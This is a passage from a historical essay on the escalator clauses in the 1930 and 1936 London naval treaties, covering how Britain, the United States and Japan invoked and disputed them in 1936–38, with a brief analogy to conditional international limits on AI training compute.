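# Escalator clauses in the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936, and what they suggest for conditional limits on AI compute

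## What the naval treaties limited, and what an escalator clause is

An escalator clause in an arms treaty lets the parties exceed an agreed limit without leaving the treaty, in response to what a state outside it does. The naval treaties that the main sea powers signed in London in 1930 and 1936 contained several such clauses, and three of them took effect between 1936 and 1938. Both treaties followed one that the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922.

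### From Washington to London

The Washington treaty dealt chiefly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in the Foreign Relations of the United States series, capped the total tonnage each power's capital ships could reach as new ships replaced old ones. The caps were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. With every ship at 35,000 tons, the caps allowed fifteen ships each for the United States and the British Empire, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The 35,000-ton limit applied only to new ships, so Britain kept the battlecruiser Hood, which already existed and displaced 41,200 tons.

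A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to close this gap and failed. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), the Americans proposed a ceiling of around 250,000 tons of cruisers, while the British wanted 70 cruisers to protect trade, which would have taken at least twice that tonnage.

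The London treaty of 1930 closed the gap for three of the five powers. Part III, which the naval reference site NavWeaps reprints in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States and the British Commonwealth could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500, and each of the three could have 52,700 tons of submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of Part III, so its limits did not bind them.

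Japan left the next conference when the British and Americans would not change the tonnage ratio, and Italy did not sign the resulting treaty. The three remaining powers dropped the limits on total tonnage and set limits only on individual ships. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) kept the 35,000-ton ceiling for battleships and cut the largest gun to 14 inches, on a condition that soon failed. The treaty was to run until the end of 1942.

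| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February 1922 | Five powers sign the Washington treaty |
| 1927 | The Geneva conference on smaller warships fails |
| 22 April 1930 | The same five sign the first London treaty; only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accept Part III |
| 25 March 1936 | The United States, France and the British Empire sign the second London treaty |
| July 1936 | Britain gives notice that it will keep more destroyers than Part III allows |
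| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and the 1930 totals expire |
| 1 April 1937 | Last date for outside powers to accept the 14-inch gun limit |
| 30 June 1938 | Britain, France and the United States raise the battleship tonnage limit |
| September 1939 | War begins in Europe |

### How the treaties measured a navy

Tonnage in these treaties means standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. A ton is 2,240 pounds. A 35,000-ton battleship that took on 4,000 tons of oil would still count as a 35,000-ton ship under the treaties. Calibre is the inside diameter of a gun's barrel, so a 16-inch gun has a barrel 16 inches (406 millimetres) across on the inside.

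An over-age ship is one past the service life at which the treaty allowed its replacement. Under the 1930 rules, a destroyer begun before 1921 became over-age twelve years after completion, so one completed in 1918 became over-age in 1930. A navy had to scrap over-age ships only if its old and new ships together exceeded the permitted total. Keeping over-age ships was therefore the cheapest way to exceed a total.

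A quantitative limit caps the total tonnage or number of ships in a class, such as the 150,000 tons allowed for British destroyers. A qualitative limit caps the size or gun calibre of each ship, such as the 35,000 tons allowed for a battleship. The Washington treaty used both for capital ships, the 1930 treaty added quantitative limits for smaller vessels, and the 1936 treaty relied on qualitative limits. The difference matters for escalator clauses because a quantitative limit leaves a navy exposed to a rival that builds more ships, while a qualitative limit leaves it exposed to a rival that builds a bigger one. A single bigger ship may be enough to cause alarm.

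### The problem, and the device

A state that accepts a cap risks falling behind one that does not. The treaty texts call a state that has accepted the obligations a "High Contracting Party", shortened here to "party". A holdout is a state that has not accepted the limit but whose conduct matters to it. In 1930 the holdouts that worried the British government were France and Italy, whose rivalry in the Mediterranean could leave a capped Royal Navy short of ships there. The U.S. State Department also saw the difficulty, and told its delegation during the conference that a pact among three powers could reasonably carry a clause "protecting the signatories in case of menacing construction".

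Without such a clause, a party that sees a country outside the treaty building warships must fall behind, break the treaty, or withdraw and free everyone else to build as well. A cap on the computation used to train AI models would put its parties in much the same position if a capable state or company stayed outside.

An escalator clause adds a further choice, which is to exceed a limit while the treaty's other obligations remain in force. The trigger may be an event, such as a country outside the treaty laying down an oversized ship, or a judgement, such as a party's own opinion that foreign building has endangered it. Once the trigger is met, a party invokes the clause by giving formal notice of how far it means to exceed the limit and why. The other parties may then exceed the limit too. The 1936 treaty calls exceeding a limit in this way a "departure". One of its clauses required no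 invocation, because the gun limit would rise automatically from 14 to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had failed to accept the lower limit by a set date.

The obvious objection to such a clause is that it leaves hardly any limit. The Spectator (1930) described the new provision as a right to increase naval strength "indefinitely" if another power's building made it necessary, and reported complaints in the United States that it undermined the whole settlement of parity with Britain. American opinion then shifted in favour of the clause, because if the treaty stopped Britain from building against a threat, the United States might find itself morally bound to help. The British Prime Minister thought there was very little danger of anyone invoking the clause, but Britain did so six years later.

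### Other ways out of a limit

The naval treaties contained several other exits, which are easy to confuse. Withdrawal was the most drastic. Any party to the Washington treaty could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in time for the treaty to end on 31 December 1936, the earliest date the text allowed. An escalator clause is meant to avoid this outcome, in which one state's departure removes all limits on every party.

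Unlike an escalator clause, a wartime suspension clause applies when a party is itself at war, whatever countries outside the treaty are building. Under the Washington treaty, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations while the fighting lasted if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. The 1936 treaty had a similar article covering any or all obligations.

Renegotiation requires consent, so a party can refuse a change it dislikes. The 1930 treaty, for example, required the parties to try to agree on new terms at a conference in 1935. An escalator clause instead gives each party a right to depart from the treaty's limits even if the others object. The two can overlap in practice. The parties negotiated the higher tonnage limit of 1938 as an amendment, but they did so knowing that the 1936 treaty already entitled each of them to depart from its limits.

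The provision most similar to the escalator clause is Article XXI of the Washington treaty (not to be confused with Article 21 of the 1930 treaty, which is an escalator clause). It applied when a party believed that "any change of circumstances" had materially affected the requirements of its national security in naval defence. The 1930 clause used almost the same language but narrowed the circumstances to new construction by powers outside Part III. Under Article XXI, the party could ask for a conference to reconsider the treaty and amend it "by mutual agreement", but unlike under the 1930 clause, it gained no right to build extra ships. The Spectator observed at the time that the Washington safeguard had provided for a further conference, whereas the new one left consultation to ordinary diplomacy.

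Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, also drew these distinctions when he commented on a draft disarmament convention after the London conference. He distinguished the escape clause from denunciation, which would have its own provision, and from changes to the articles, which counted as modification. He also traced the draft's wording on consultation to the London treaty and, before that, to the Washington treaty.

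### The name and the three uses

The 1930 clause seems to have become known as an escalator only after it was new. On 17 April 1930 a member of the House of Commons asked about the "so-called Safeguard Clause", according to Hansard (1930), the record of British parliamentary debates. On 4 September 1936 the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that the provision, called a "safeguarding" or "escape" clause in 1930, was "now generally known" as the escalator. Officials soon applied the word to the 1936 treaty too. In a telegram of 8 March 1938 Hull (1938), Stimson's successor as Secretary of State, wrote of invoking "the escalator clause" and of "escalation under Article 25", that treaty's main safeguard.

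The three uses were these:

- In 1936 Britain invoked Article 21 of the 1930 treaty to keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers above its limit, and the United States and Japan responded with increases of their own, Japan's including submarines.
- In 1937 the 14-inch limit on battleship guns lapsed because Japan would not accept it, and the maximum went back to 16 inches.
- In 1938 Britain, France and the United States, acting under Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, signed a protocol that raised the battleship tonnage limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

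The second and third of these were separate events, but many accounts merge them into one, in which a single escalator clause raised the limits on both guns and tonnage. The historian Matthew Wright, in a 2018 article for the naval history site Navy General Board, calls this a common misconception and finds it even in a standard work, Robert Dulin and William Garzke's 1976 book on American battleships. The treaty text supports him, since the provision on guns contained nothing about displacement and Article 25 was a separate clause with its own trigger. Wright is wrong, however, that departures under Article 25 required the agreement of all the signatories. The article required them to consult, but after three months each could depart without the others' consent.

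The shared nickname probably added to the confusion. Wright uses "escalator clause" for the provision on guns, while Hull used it for Article 25. Press reports at the time were also unclear. A dispatch in the Timaru Herald, *Naval Policy* (1938), described a protocol between Britain and the Soviet Union as providing for 45,000 tons and a calibre of 16 inches, and a reader could easily have taken both figures as new. On the day the main protocol was signed, Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, had told the Commons that the new tonnage limit replaced the old one and that the existing 16-inch maximum "remains unchanged" (Hansard, 1938).

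## The 1930 clause and its use over destroyers and submarines in 1936

### Why only three powers accepted the totals

France and Italy stayed out of Part III of the 1930 treaty because they could not agree on the size of their fleets. Italy had obtained equality with France in capital ships at Washington and wanted the right to as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, but France refused. Both countries did accept the parts of the treaty that capped most submarines at 2,000 tons each and set rules for attacks on merchant ships. Article 24, in the treaty text at NavWeaps, provided for all five powers to agree later on a date and conditions for bringing France and Italy into Part III, but they never did.

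The other three powers accepted these totals, in tons of standard displacement:

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty treated cruisers as one category with two sub-categories, (a) for heavy cruisers and (b) for light ones. It defined a destroyer as a ship that displaced no more than 1,850 tons and carried guns of no more than 5.1 inches.

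Article 16 limited each navy's completed tonnage only as of 31 December 1936, the day Part III expired, and obliged each navy to dispose of its surplus gradually before then. The limit would therefore affect a navy with too many old ships mainly in the last months of 1936, when it would have to scrap the surplus.

The treaty created a problem for Britain because it limited British destroyers, the country's main defence against submarines, to 150,000 tons while France and Italy could build as many submarines as they liked. In 1936 the New Zealand Herald called the safeguard an "afterthought" that the three governments added once France and Italy had declined to accept limits.

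### How Article 21 worked

The safeguard became Article 21, a single paragraph that sets out the following steps:

1. A power outside Part III builds new warships.
2. A party concludes that this building has materially affected its national security needs in cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The test is "the opinion of that Party".
3. The party notifies the others of the increase it requires in each category, with its reasons, and may then make the increase.
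4. Each of the other parties may make "a proportionate increase" in the category or categories that the notice specifies.
5. Those other parties "promptly advise with each other through diplomatic channels".

The article contained no waiting period, no ceiling on the increase and no procedure for challenging the reasons. Consultation came after the right to build had arisen, so nobody could use it to block an increase.

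The trigger was narrower than the rest of the article. It required new construction, so neither a rival's decision to keep its old ships nor a general worsening of international relations counted. The construction also had to be by a power outside Part III. If Britain added destroyers against French submarines and Japan then took its proportionate share, Britain could not cite Japan's extra ships to justify a further increase. On paper, each outside threat allowed only one round of increases. But the party that wanted more ships also judged whether it had met the test, so the narrow wording could restrain only a government that took it seriously.

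Article 21 did not define "proportionate", which might have meant the same percentage of each party's own total or the same tonnage. The article also did not say whether "category" meant all cruisers or only heavy or light ones, a question that came up in Washington before the treaty was in force.

### The American dispute over light and heavy cruisers

The Senate Committee on Naval Affairs held hearings from 14 to 29 May 1930 on how the treaty would affect American defence, according to *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), the U.S. Senate's abstract of the testimony. One difficulty in the American debate was how the United States could respond if Britain used Article 21 to add light cruisers. The American navy preferred large cruisers with 8-inch guns, while Britain still wanted a large number of cruisers, as it had at Geneva.

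Even Americans who had helped to make the treaty disagreed about what it meant. Charles Francis Adams, the Secretary of the Navy and a delegate to the London conference, thought that a British increase in light cruisers would entitle the United States to heavy ones. Senator David Reed, also a delegate, and Admiral William Pratt, a naval adviser at the conference, thought that it would not.

The wording gave some support to each side. Adams could point out that Article 15 treated cruisers as one category and that Article 21 referred to categories. But an exchange of notes about Article 19, which governed replacements, weakened his case. In May and June 1930 the United States agreed with Japan and Britain that "category" in that article meant "category or sub-category", so that only a light cruiser could replace a light cruiser. A separate cap also limited the United States to eighteen heavy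 cruisers, and Article 21 provided for increases in tonnage without mentioning numbers.

If Britain had added 19,220 tons of light cruisers, a tenth of its light-cruiser total, the United States could have added a tenth to its own light-cruiser total, or 14,350 tons, under Pratt and Reed's reading. Under Adams's reading, the British increase was 5.7 per cent of all British cruiser tonnage, so the United States could have added 5.7 per cent to its own cruiser total of 323,500 tons. That would have been 18,300 tons, nearly enough for two of the largest heavy cruisers.

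The US Senate approved the 1930 London Naval Treaty on 21 July 1930 by 58 votes to 9. Most of the opposition came from senators who wanted a larger navy. The Senate attached an understanding that no secret agreement modified the treaty's terms, but it did not change Article 21, the escalator clause.

### Britain's notice of July 1936

Britain had decided to use the clause months before it gave notice. On 3 February 1936, during the second London conference, Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, reported a conversation between the two navies' professional heads in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. According to Davis (1936), the British intended to scrap their surplus cruisers but to invoke the escalator clause for 40,000 tons of destroyers. They planned a future force of 150,000 tons of destroyers within the age limit and 40,000 tons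 beyond it. Britain was thus planning the size of navy it meant to keep after the treaty ended.

The New Zealand Herald gave two reasons for Britain's use of the clause. The first was that powers outside Part III had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe, where Germany was also building them again under an agreement with Britain. The second was that most of Britain's destroyers dated from 1917 to 1919 and so reached the end of their treaty life almost together, with 117 completing their service and only 27 new ones due to replace them. The foreign submarines closely fitted the trigger in Article 21. The ageing of the British fleet was no part of that trigger, but it explains why the shortage was so large and why keeping old ships was the obvious remedy.

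The British government first tried to arrange the matter by consent. It sent Washington memoranda on 2 and 6 May about increases in destroyers and changes among its cruisers. *Britain to Exceed Treaty Limits*, a press dispatch from Washington reprinted in the newspaper archive Papers Past, reported the feeling in Washington that Britain had a clear legal right to more ships if it believed competitive building endangered it.

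The American reply, however, steered Britain away from negotiation. According to Hull's 4 June summary in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, the United States appreciated the friendly spirit of the proposal but thought it preferable for Britain to invoke Article 21. The United States reserved the right to keep a proportionate amount of extra destroyer tonnage if Britain did so. This suited Washington because an agreed exception would have made the United States jointly responsible for raising the limit. Invoking the article left that responsibility with Britain and gave the United States the right to match the increase without bargaining.

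On 24 June a member of the House of Commons asked whether the government would now use the clause, since the United States and Japan were reluctant to discuss the proposal. Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, replied that the question was still under consideration (Hansard 1936). On 15 July Britain notified the American and Japanese ambassadors that it was invoking Article 21 to keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers above its allowance, which would bring its destroyer total to 190,000 tons.

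The United States followed on 14 August. The State Department's *List of Papers*, an index to the published correspondence, describes a memorandum to Japan announcing that the United States would exercise its right under Article 21 in view of the British action. The United States sent a similar memorandum to London. The Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936) reported that the United States would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers. Britain's notice was enough to permit this under Article 21, and the United States did not have to show that European or any other submarines threatened it.

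### What "proportionate" meant for Japan

Britain's 40,000 tons represented an increase of 26.7 per cent on its 150,000-ton quota. For the United States it made no difference how anyone read "proportionate", because its destroyer quota was also 150,000 tons. For Japan, with a quota of 105,500 tons, the two possible meanings led to quite different figures:

| Reading of "proportionate" | Japan's increase (tons) | Japan's new total (tons) | Share of the British total of 190,000 |
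|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage of its own quota | 28,133 | 133,633 | 70.3% |
| Same tonnage as Britain | 40,000 | 145,500 | 76.6% |

Only the percentage reading preserves the ratio the parties negotiated in 1930, when Japan's quota was 70.3 per cent of Britain's. The Japanese government evidently read the word this way, since its reply to Britain claimed a share of 28,000 tons, which is the figure this reading gives, rounded down.

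Japan took only part of that share in destroyers. Its note of 31 August announced that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines above the treaty figures. The Horowhenua Chronicle reported Japan's explanation that it did not have enough over-age destroyers to make up the total. The two amounts added up to 26,657 tons, about 1,500 short of the full entitlement. The extra destroyers equalled 10.5 per cent of Japan's destroyer quota, and the extra submarines equalled 29.6 per cent of its submarine quota.

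Japan had already wanted new submarines in 1930. During that year's conference, *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relayed a Tokyo newspaper's account of a meeting at which the chief of the naval staff objected to the prime minister, among other things, that Japan would be unable to build new submarines before 1936. The final treaty let Japan start some replacements early, but its existing submarines still exceeded the quota. In May 1936 the Nelson Evening Mail's *London Naval Treaty* (1936) put Japan's submarines at 74,000 tons and reported a suggestion that Japan might ask to keep part of the surplus as compensation for Britain's destroyers.

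### Transfers between categories

Japan was in effect moving part of a destroyer increase into submarines. Article 17 of the treaty allowed transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers, and it limited a transfer to a tenth of the total for the category that received it. Even if it had covered submarines, Japan could have transferred only 5,270 tons, a tenth of its submarine quota and about a third of what it wanted to keep.

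The United States used Article 17 itself that autumn. It told Japan in November that it would retain 19,000 tons of destroyers under the article, according to the State Department's index. The Evening Star's *British Naval Strength* (1936) reported that the transfer from cruisers would leave the United States with 209,000 tons of destroyers when the treaty expired, compared with Britain's 190,000.

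The American transfer of 19,000 tons was a tenth of the destroyer quota as raised under Article 21. A tenth of the original quota would have been 15,000 tons. By the American calculation, therefore, the escalator increase of 40,000 tons also enlarged the permissible transfer by 4,000. Britain's notice had raised the American destroyer quota by 27 per cent, but with the transfer the United States ended up 39 per cent above the original quota. The transferred tonnage came out of the light-cruiser allowance, so it did not raise the American total for the two types together, but it shows how an increase under an escalator clause can carry over into other provisions that use the same limit as their base.

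### The American objection to Japan's submarines

On 10 September 1936 the State Department told the Japanese government that it had no legal basis for keeping submarines in place of destroyers unless it invoked Article 21. The same day Claude Swanson, the Secretary of the Navy, told reporters that the plan would violate the treaty. The Southland Times' *Japan's Naval Plans* (1936) also reported that the United States would do nothing until it knew the plan was official.

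The American case followed from the treaty's text. Britain had specified destroyers in its notice, and Article 21 allowed the other parties to increase only the category specified. If Japan wanted more submarines, it had to say that its own security required them. Britain and the United States would then each gain the right to 15,598 more tons of submarines, because all three countries had the same submarine quota.

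The proportionate right was worth much less to Britain in practice, because the treaty had only months left and the right helped only a navy that already owned the ships. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Japanese Navy* (1936) reported that the British Empire had 36 submarines within the age limit, totalling 44,769 tons, and 13 worn-out ones. That left Britain with no useful surplus to set against Japan's. The United States had 24 within the age limit and another 56 that had served in the war, so it at least had old boats it could keep.

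Japan had 67 completed submarines and would normally have had to scrap 20. By the newspaper's figures, the extra tonnage would save 12 of those 20 and leave Japan with 59, of which 56 would still be within the treaty's 13-year age limit. If that is right, at least nine of the twelve were not over-age, although American and British officials generally called them old submarines. Japan would keep comparatively modern boats, while Britain and the United States kept destroyers from the First World War.

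The British government took this more calmly than the Americans did. On 7 September Sir Robert Craigie, a senior Foreign Office official, told the American ambassador, Bingham, that Britain was not inclined to see the practical consequences as "very alarming". He added that it was unclear how Japan had arrived at its figures and that the Admiralty had asked for the details (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The State Department's index summarises this telegram as expressing "British alarm", which reverses Craigie's meaning.

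### Britain's five cruisers and Japan's own invocation

Britain soon had its own reason to want flexible treatment. Its plans for its surplus cruisers had changed several times during the year. In February it intended to keep three large Hawkins-class cruisers by giving them smaller guns, which would make them light cruisers under the treaty, and to use a fourth as a training ship. By late September Craigie was telling the Americans that Britain would also like to keep five small cruisers of the older C class, which it was due to scrap by the end of the year.

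Washington held Britain to the same rule it had applied to Japan. The State Department's index lists an instruction of 28 October to tell Craigie that the United States had to insist on applying Article 21 strictly to the cruisers, and a November memorandum to the same effect. Britain accepted this, and on 17 December Hoare told the Commons that it would invoke Article 21. The United States had said it would not object on those terms, and he expected a favourable answer from Japan. Winston Churchill, who had raised the question, congratulated him on a "considerable achievement" (Hansard (1936)).

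Britain formally notified Washington and Tokyo a few days later. It promised to keep the ships for no more than five years of peacetime service and to use them as anti-aircraft ships with lighter guns, according to the British wireless report *Britain to Retain Five Cruisers* in Papers Past. Article 21 did not require these conditions. Britain seems to have offered them to make the increase easier for the other parties to accept, though it did not strictly need their consent.

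Japan also came round to the American procedure on the day that Hoare spoke. Kawahara, a secretary at the Japanese embassy, brought the State Department an urgent message from Tokyo. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the Japanese government was now prepared to invoke Article 21 for its submarines, in view of the American suggestion and Britain's decision to invoke it for cruisers. It first wanted to be sure that Washington would not object if it gave national defence in the present international situation as the reason. It did not withdraw its earlier opinion that it could have kept the submarines without invoking anything.

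The officials handed Kawahara an informal statement that the United States did not question Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided that Japan used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising tonnage limits. Japan gave formal notice on 28 December, three days before the treaty expired. The notice was for 15,598 tons, the same figure Japan had announced in August.

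The American objection therefore saved no tonnage, but it secured a matching right in submarines, which the United States used on 30 December when it announced that it would retain a proportionate amount. The objection also prevented a precedent under which a party could respond to an increase in one type of ship by adding another type that its rivals had no right to match.

In the last round of notes about cruisers, Japan responded to Britain by keeping one old light cruiser, the 3,120-ton Tsushima, as Saito informed Washington in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan was entitled to keep much more. British cruisers of the C and D classes averaged about 4,500 tons, so Britain's five ships came to somewhat over 20,000 tons, or roughly 11 per cent of its light-cruiser total. The same percentage would have allowed Japan about 11,000 tons. The United States also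 reserved the right to a proportionate increase in cruisers, but the Evening Star reported that it had no over-age cruisers to keep. The 1930 argument about light and heavy cruisers was therefore never settled, even when Britain finally used the clause for light ones.

By the end of the year the three governments had claimed these increases above the 1930 totals:

| Party | Destroyers | Submarines | Light cruisers |
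|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 40,000 tons | none | five ships |
| United States | 40,000 tons, and 19,000 by transfer | up to 15,598 tons in response to Japan | a right to respond to Britain, but no over-age ships to keep |
| Japan | 11,059 tons | 15,598 tons | one ship of 3,120 tons |

### What the increases changed

Britain had invoked the clause twice and Japan once within six months, in notices given in July and December 1936, and each notice had led to a response. At least one later study of the treaty wrongly says that no party ever invoked the clause. The mistake is easier to understand because none of the notices led to a new ship. When a member asked Hoare whether the cruiser notice would affect the American and Japanese building programmes, he answered that it might raise questions of scrapping, "but certainly not of building".

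The immediate effect of Article 21 was that Britain could lawfully keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap just before the limit on them expired at the end of 1936. The 1936 treaty set no new totals. Davis (1936) called this omission "regrettable but unavoidable" in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, when he presented the treaty for ratification in May. From 1 January 1937 Britain could own as many destroyers as it wished, but new ones would take years to build, and it could not recover any that it had scrapped in December.

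For the same reason, 1936 was an easy test of whether governments would follow the procedure. Japan was already leaving the treaty system, yet it still invoked Article 21 three days before the treaty expired. The formality evidently had some value to Japan, or at least to its relations with Washington. Complying also required almost no sacrifice, since Japan kept its submarines and any right the others gained to match them would become irrelevant within the week.

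In December the governments also largely disregarded the trigger. Article 21 could be invoked only in response to new construction by an outside power, and Britain's July notice could rest on the submarines that others were building in Europe. In December Hoare justified keeping the cruisers by the "deterioration of the general international situation", and Kawahara spoke just as broadly of national defence. Neither mentioned foreign shipbuilding, though both governments could have done so. The Horowhenua Chronicle had reported in September that Washington expected Japan to cite the Soviet submarines in the Pacific, which would have met the wording exactly. By accepting that Japan was the sole judge of its needs, the United States allowed a declaration of need to replace a test that contained at least one checkable fact.

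The other weakness was in the matching right, which allowed an increase prompted by events in one ocean to lead to increases in another. Britain wanted destroyers because of submarines in European waters. Its notice entitled Japan to more destroyers, Japan took more than half of its share as submarines, and those submarines entitled the United States to keep more of its own. The New Zealand Herald complained at the time that a problem "centred at first in the Mediterranean" had spread to the Pacific, and feared an accelerated construction race there. The percentages kept the three navies roughly in their agreed ratio, as the drafters had intended, but raised the ceilings of two powers that had not claimed to face the same threat.

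On 30 December, after the last of these notices and a day before the totals expired, the head of the State Department's Western European division told the British embassy that the United States still favoured reducing armaments and regretted the increases.

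## The safeguards written into the 1936 treaty

### Why the treaty limited only individual ships

The second London conference opened on 9 December 1935 with all five Washington powers present. The first item on the agenda was Japan's demand for a "common upper limit", which would have replaced the Washington ratio of 5:5:3 between the United States, Britain and Japan with the same ceiling on total naval tonnage for every power. Davis said in the closing statement he cabled home on 15 January 1936 that the Japanese hoped for a ceiling so low that Japan too would have to make substantial cuts. Even a ceiling at Japan's Washington figure for capital ships, 315,000 tons, would have required the Americans and the British to give up 210,000 tons each.

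The Japanese delegation argued that equal limits would prevent any navy from menacing another. Davis replied that equal navies would not give equal security, because the number of ships a country needs depends on its distance from rivals, its coastline and its outlying possessions. Japan had few distant commitments, so a fleet as large as the American one would give it far more than it needed for defence. Christopher Hall's 1982 Oxford thesis, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, which is based on both governments' records, adds that Japan offered to let Britain exceed the common limit because of its "greater responsibilities", but insisted on parity with the United States. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief Japanese delegate, refused to discuss anything else until he had parity. According to Time's *Naval Conference Dooms Double Barrels*, he immediately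 rejected Davis's proposal to cut all navies by 20 per cent. Japan left the conference on 15 January.

Limits on total tonnage were already losing support before Japan left. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35 per cent the size of the British one, and France would then not accept new European totals. In July the British government publicly gave up the ratio principle. Davis later told a Senate committee that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the existing limits and ratios (Davis). On 4 March 1936 Lord Stanley, a junior Admiralty minister, told the House of Commons that proposals to limit totals were "no longer under consideration" (Hansard (1936)).

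The size of individual ships remained unsettled, and the United States was the obstacle. On 18 February the French ambassador in Washington asked the Americans to accept a smaller battleship. He claimed that every other naval delegation in London had agreed to reduce the maximum from 35,000 to 28,000 tons and the largest gun from 16 inches to 12. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)* records that he thought even a slight reduction might make the treaty acceptable to French opinion. The Americans answered that a small cut in one type of ship did not deserve so much emphasis, and sent the question back to the conference.

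The ambassador probably overstated how isolated the Americans were. In January Admiral Chatfield, the Royal Navy's First Sea Lord, had told his American counterpart, Admiral Standley, that all Europe wanted smaller ships but that the British no longer felt so strongly about it. He said they might still ask for smaller ships at the conference "for public consumption" (Davis). Standley argued that American opinion would not support an agreement that weakened the United States relative to an unrestricted Japan. The 35,000-ton limit therefore stayed, and Article 4(2) dealt with guns separately. The Spectator's *Naval Conference Salvage* (1936) called the result "particularly disappointing" and blamed the United States. France obtained only Article 28, under which the parties would discuss smaller battleships again in 1940 and 1941.

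Italy dropped out at the end of February. Dino Grandi, its ambassador in London, told Davis that Italy could not commit itself while it was at war in Abyssinia and under League of Nations sanctions. He also had technical objections, but said that Mussolini could concede those if the political difficulty were resolved. France then hesitated to sign without Italy. By Hall's account, it decided to sign when it learned that Britain and the United States might take Germany as the third signatory instead. Britain, the United States and France signed on 25 March.

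### Who wrote the safeguards

President Roosevelt had asked for an escape clause before the conference met. At a White House meeting on 19 November 1935, he told Davis and Standley to keep seeking limits on total fleet size. If Japan walked out, they could settle for limits on ship size, provided that the parties could exceed them once a non-signatory did. Hall calls this the first official American recognition that the ratio system might have to be abandoned. The State Department's index of the correspondence records that Roosevelt repeated the condition on 20 January 1936, five days after Japan left.

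The British also contributed to the safeguards. The same index lists a telegram of 26 January that explained British proposals "with indication of escape clauses", and by 19 March Davis was explaining the draft of Articles 24 and 25 to Washington. It is less certain who wrote Article 25. When the parties met in London on 12 April 1938 to discuss using it, Chatfield said that its wording was the American delegation's, according to the American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. Chatfield had a reason to stress this, since he was trying to persuade a reluctant United States to agree on a new limit. But his claim fits Roosevelt's instructions, and Kennedy's telegram records no American objection to it.

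### How Article 25 worked

Article 25 applied when a state outside the treaty authorised, constructed or acquired a battleship, aircraft carrier or submarine that exceeded the treaty's limits. According to the text at NavWeaps, the limits were 23,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns for a carrier, and 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns for a submarine. A single ship was enough, and because authorising it counted, a party did not have to wait for a rival to lay the keel.

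The Article 25 trigger was narrower than the 1930 one, which any new warship built by a country outside the treaty could meet. Under Article 25, such a country could build twenty battleships of 35,000 tons without giving any party the right to build a larger one. A party could depart from the limits only if an oversized ship existed or had been officially approved, and if the party considered the departure necessary for its national security. The article set no standard of evidence for the existence or approval of such a ship, and gave nobody responsibility for establishing it. This caused difficulty in 1938, when the parties suspected Japan of building oversized ships but could not prove it.

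A party that wanted to depart from the limits first had to notify the others, "stating precisely the nature and extent" of the proposed departure and giving its reasons. The parties then had to consult and try to reduce the departures to a minimum. This reversed the order of the 1930 clause and gave the other parties a chance to argue for a smaller increase before anyone could lawfully make one.

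The other parties could not block a departure, however. Three months after the first notice, each party could depart from the limits, subject to any agreement they had reached in the meantime. The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so a party that disliked every compromise on offer could wait ninety days and then depart.

After the ninety days, every party was free to depart from the limit, including any that had given no notice. The 1930 clause had required the other parties to keep their increases in proportion to that of the state giving notice, but the 1936 treaty did not. If Britain announced a 40,000-ton battleship, the United States could build one of 50,000 tons once the period ended, provided it considered that necessary. Proportionate increases make sense when each navy has its own quota, but the 1936 treaty set the same limit on ship size for all parties. It did not make the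 size in the notice the new limit for everyone, so there would be no upper limit unless the consultations produced one.

A party did not have to respond with the same type of ship that had prompted the response. An oversized foreign submarine could in principle allow it to exceed the limits on battleships, carriers and large cruisers as well. It could also give its old ships bigger guns, which Article 3 otherwise prohibited. Washington's objection to Japan's submarines in September 1936 would have had no basis under Article 25.

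A departure could last until the treaty expired at the end of 1942. If the holdout cancelled or scrapped its ship, the old limit would not return unless the parties agreed to restore it.

Once the ninety days were over, a party could also change its building programme and redesign ships already under construction. It still had to send the others a new ship's particulars before laying the keel, but it no longer had to wait the four months required for an ordinary ship. A navy that prepared its design during the consultations could therefore start an oversized battleship about ninety days after giving notice, while an ordinary one required at least 120 days. The waiting period gave the other parties time to negotiate, but it was too short to do much to deter a determined government.

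### Cruisers, war and other changes

Three other articles allowed a party to set aside some of its obligations. The table compares them with Article 25.

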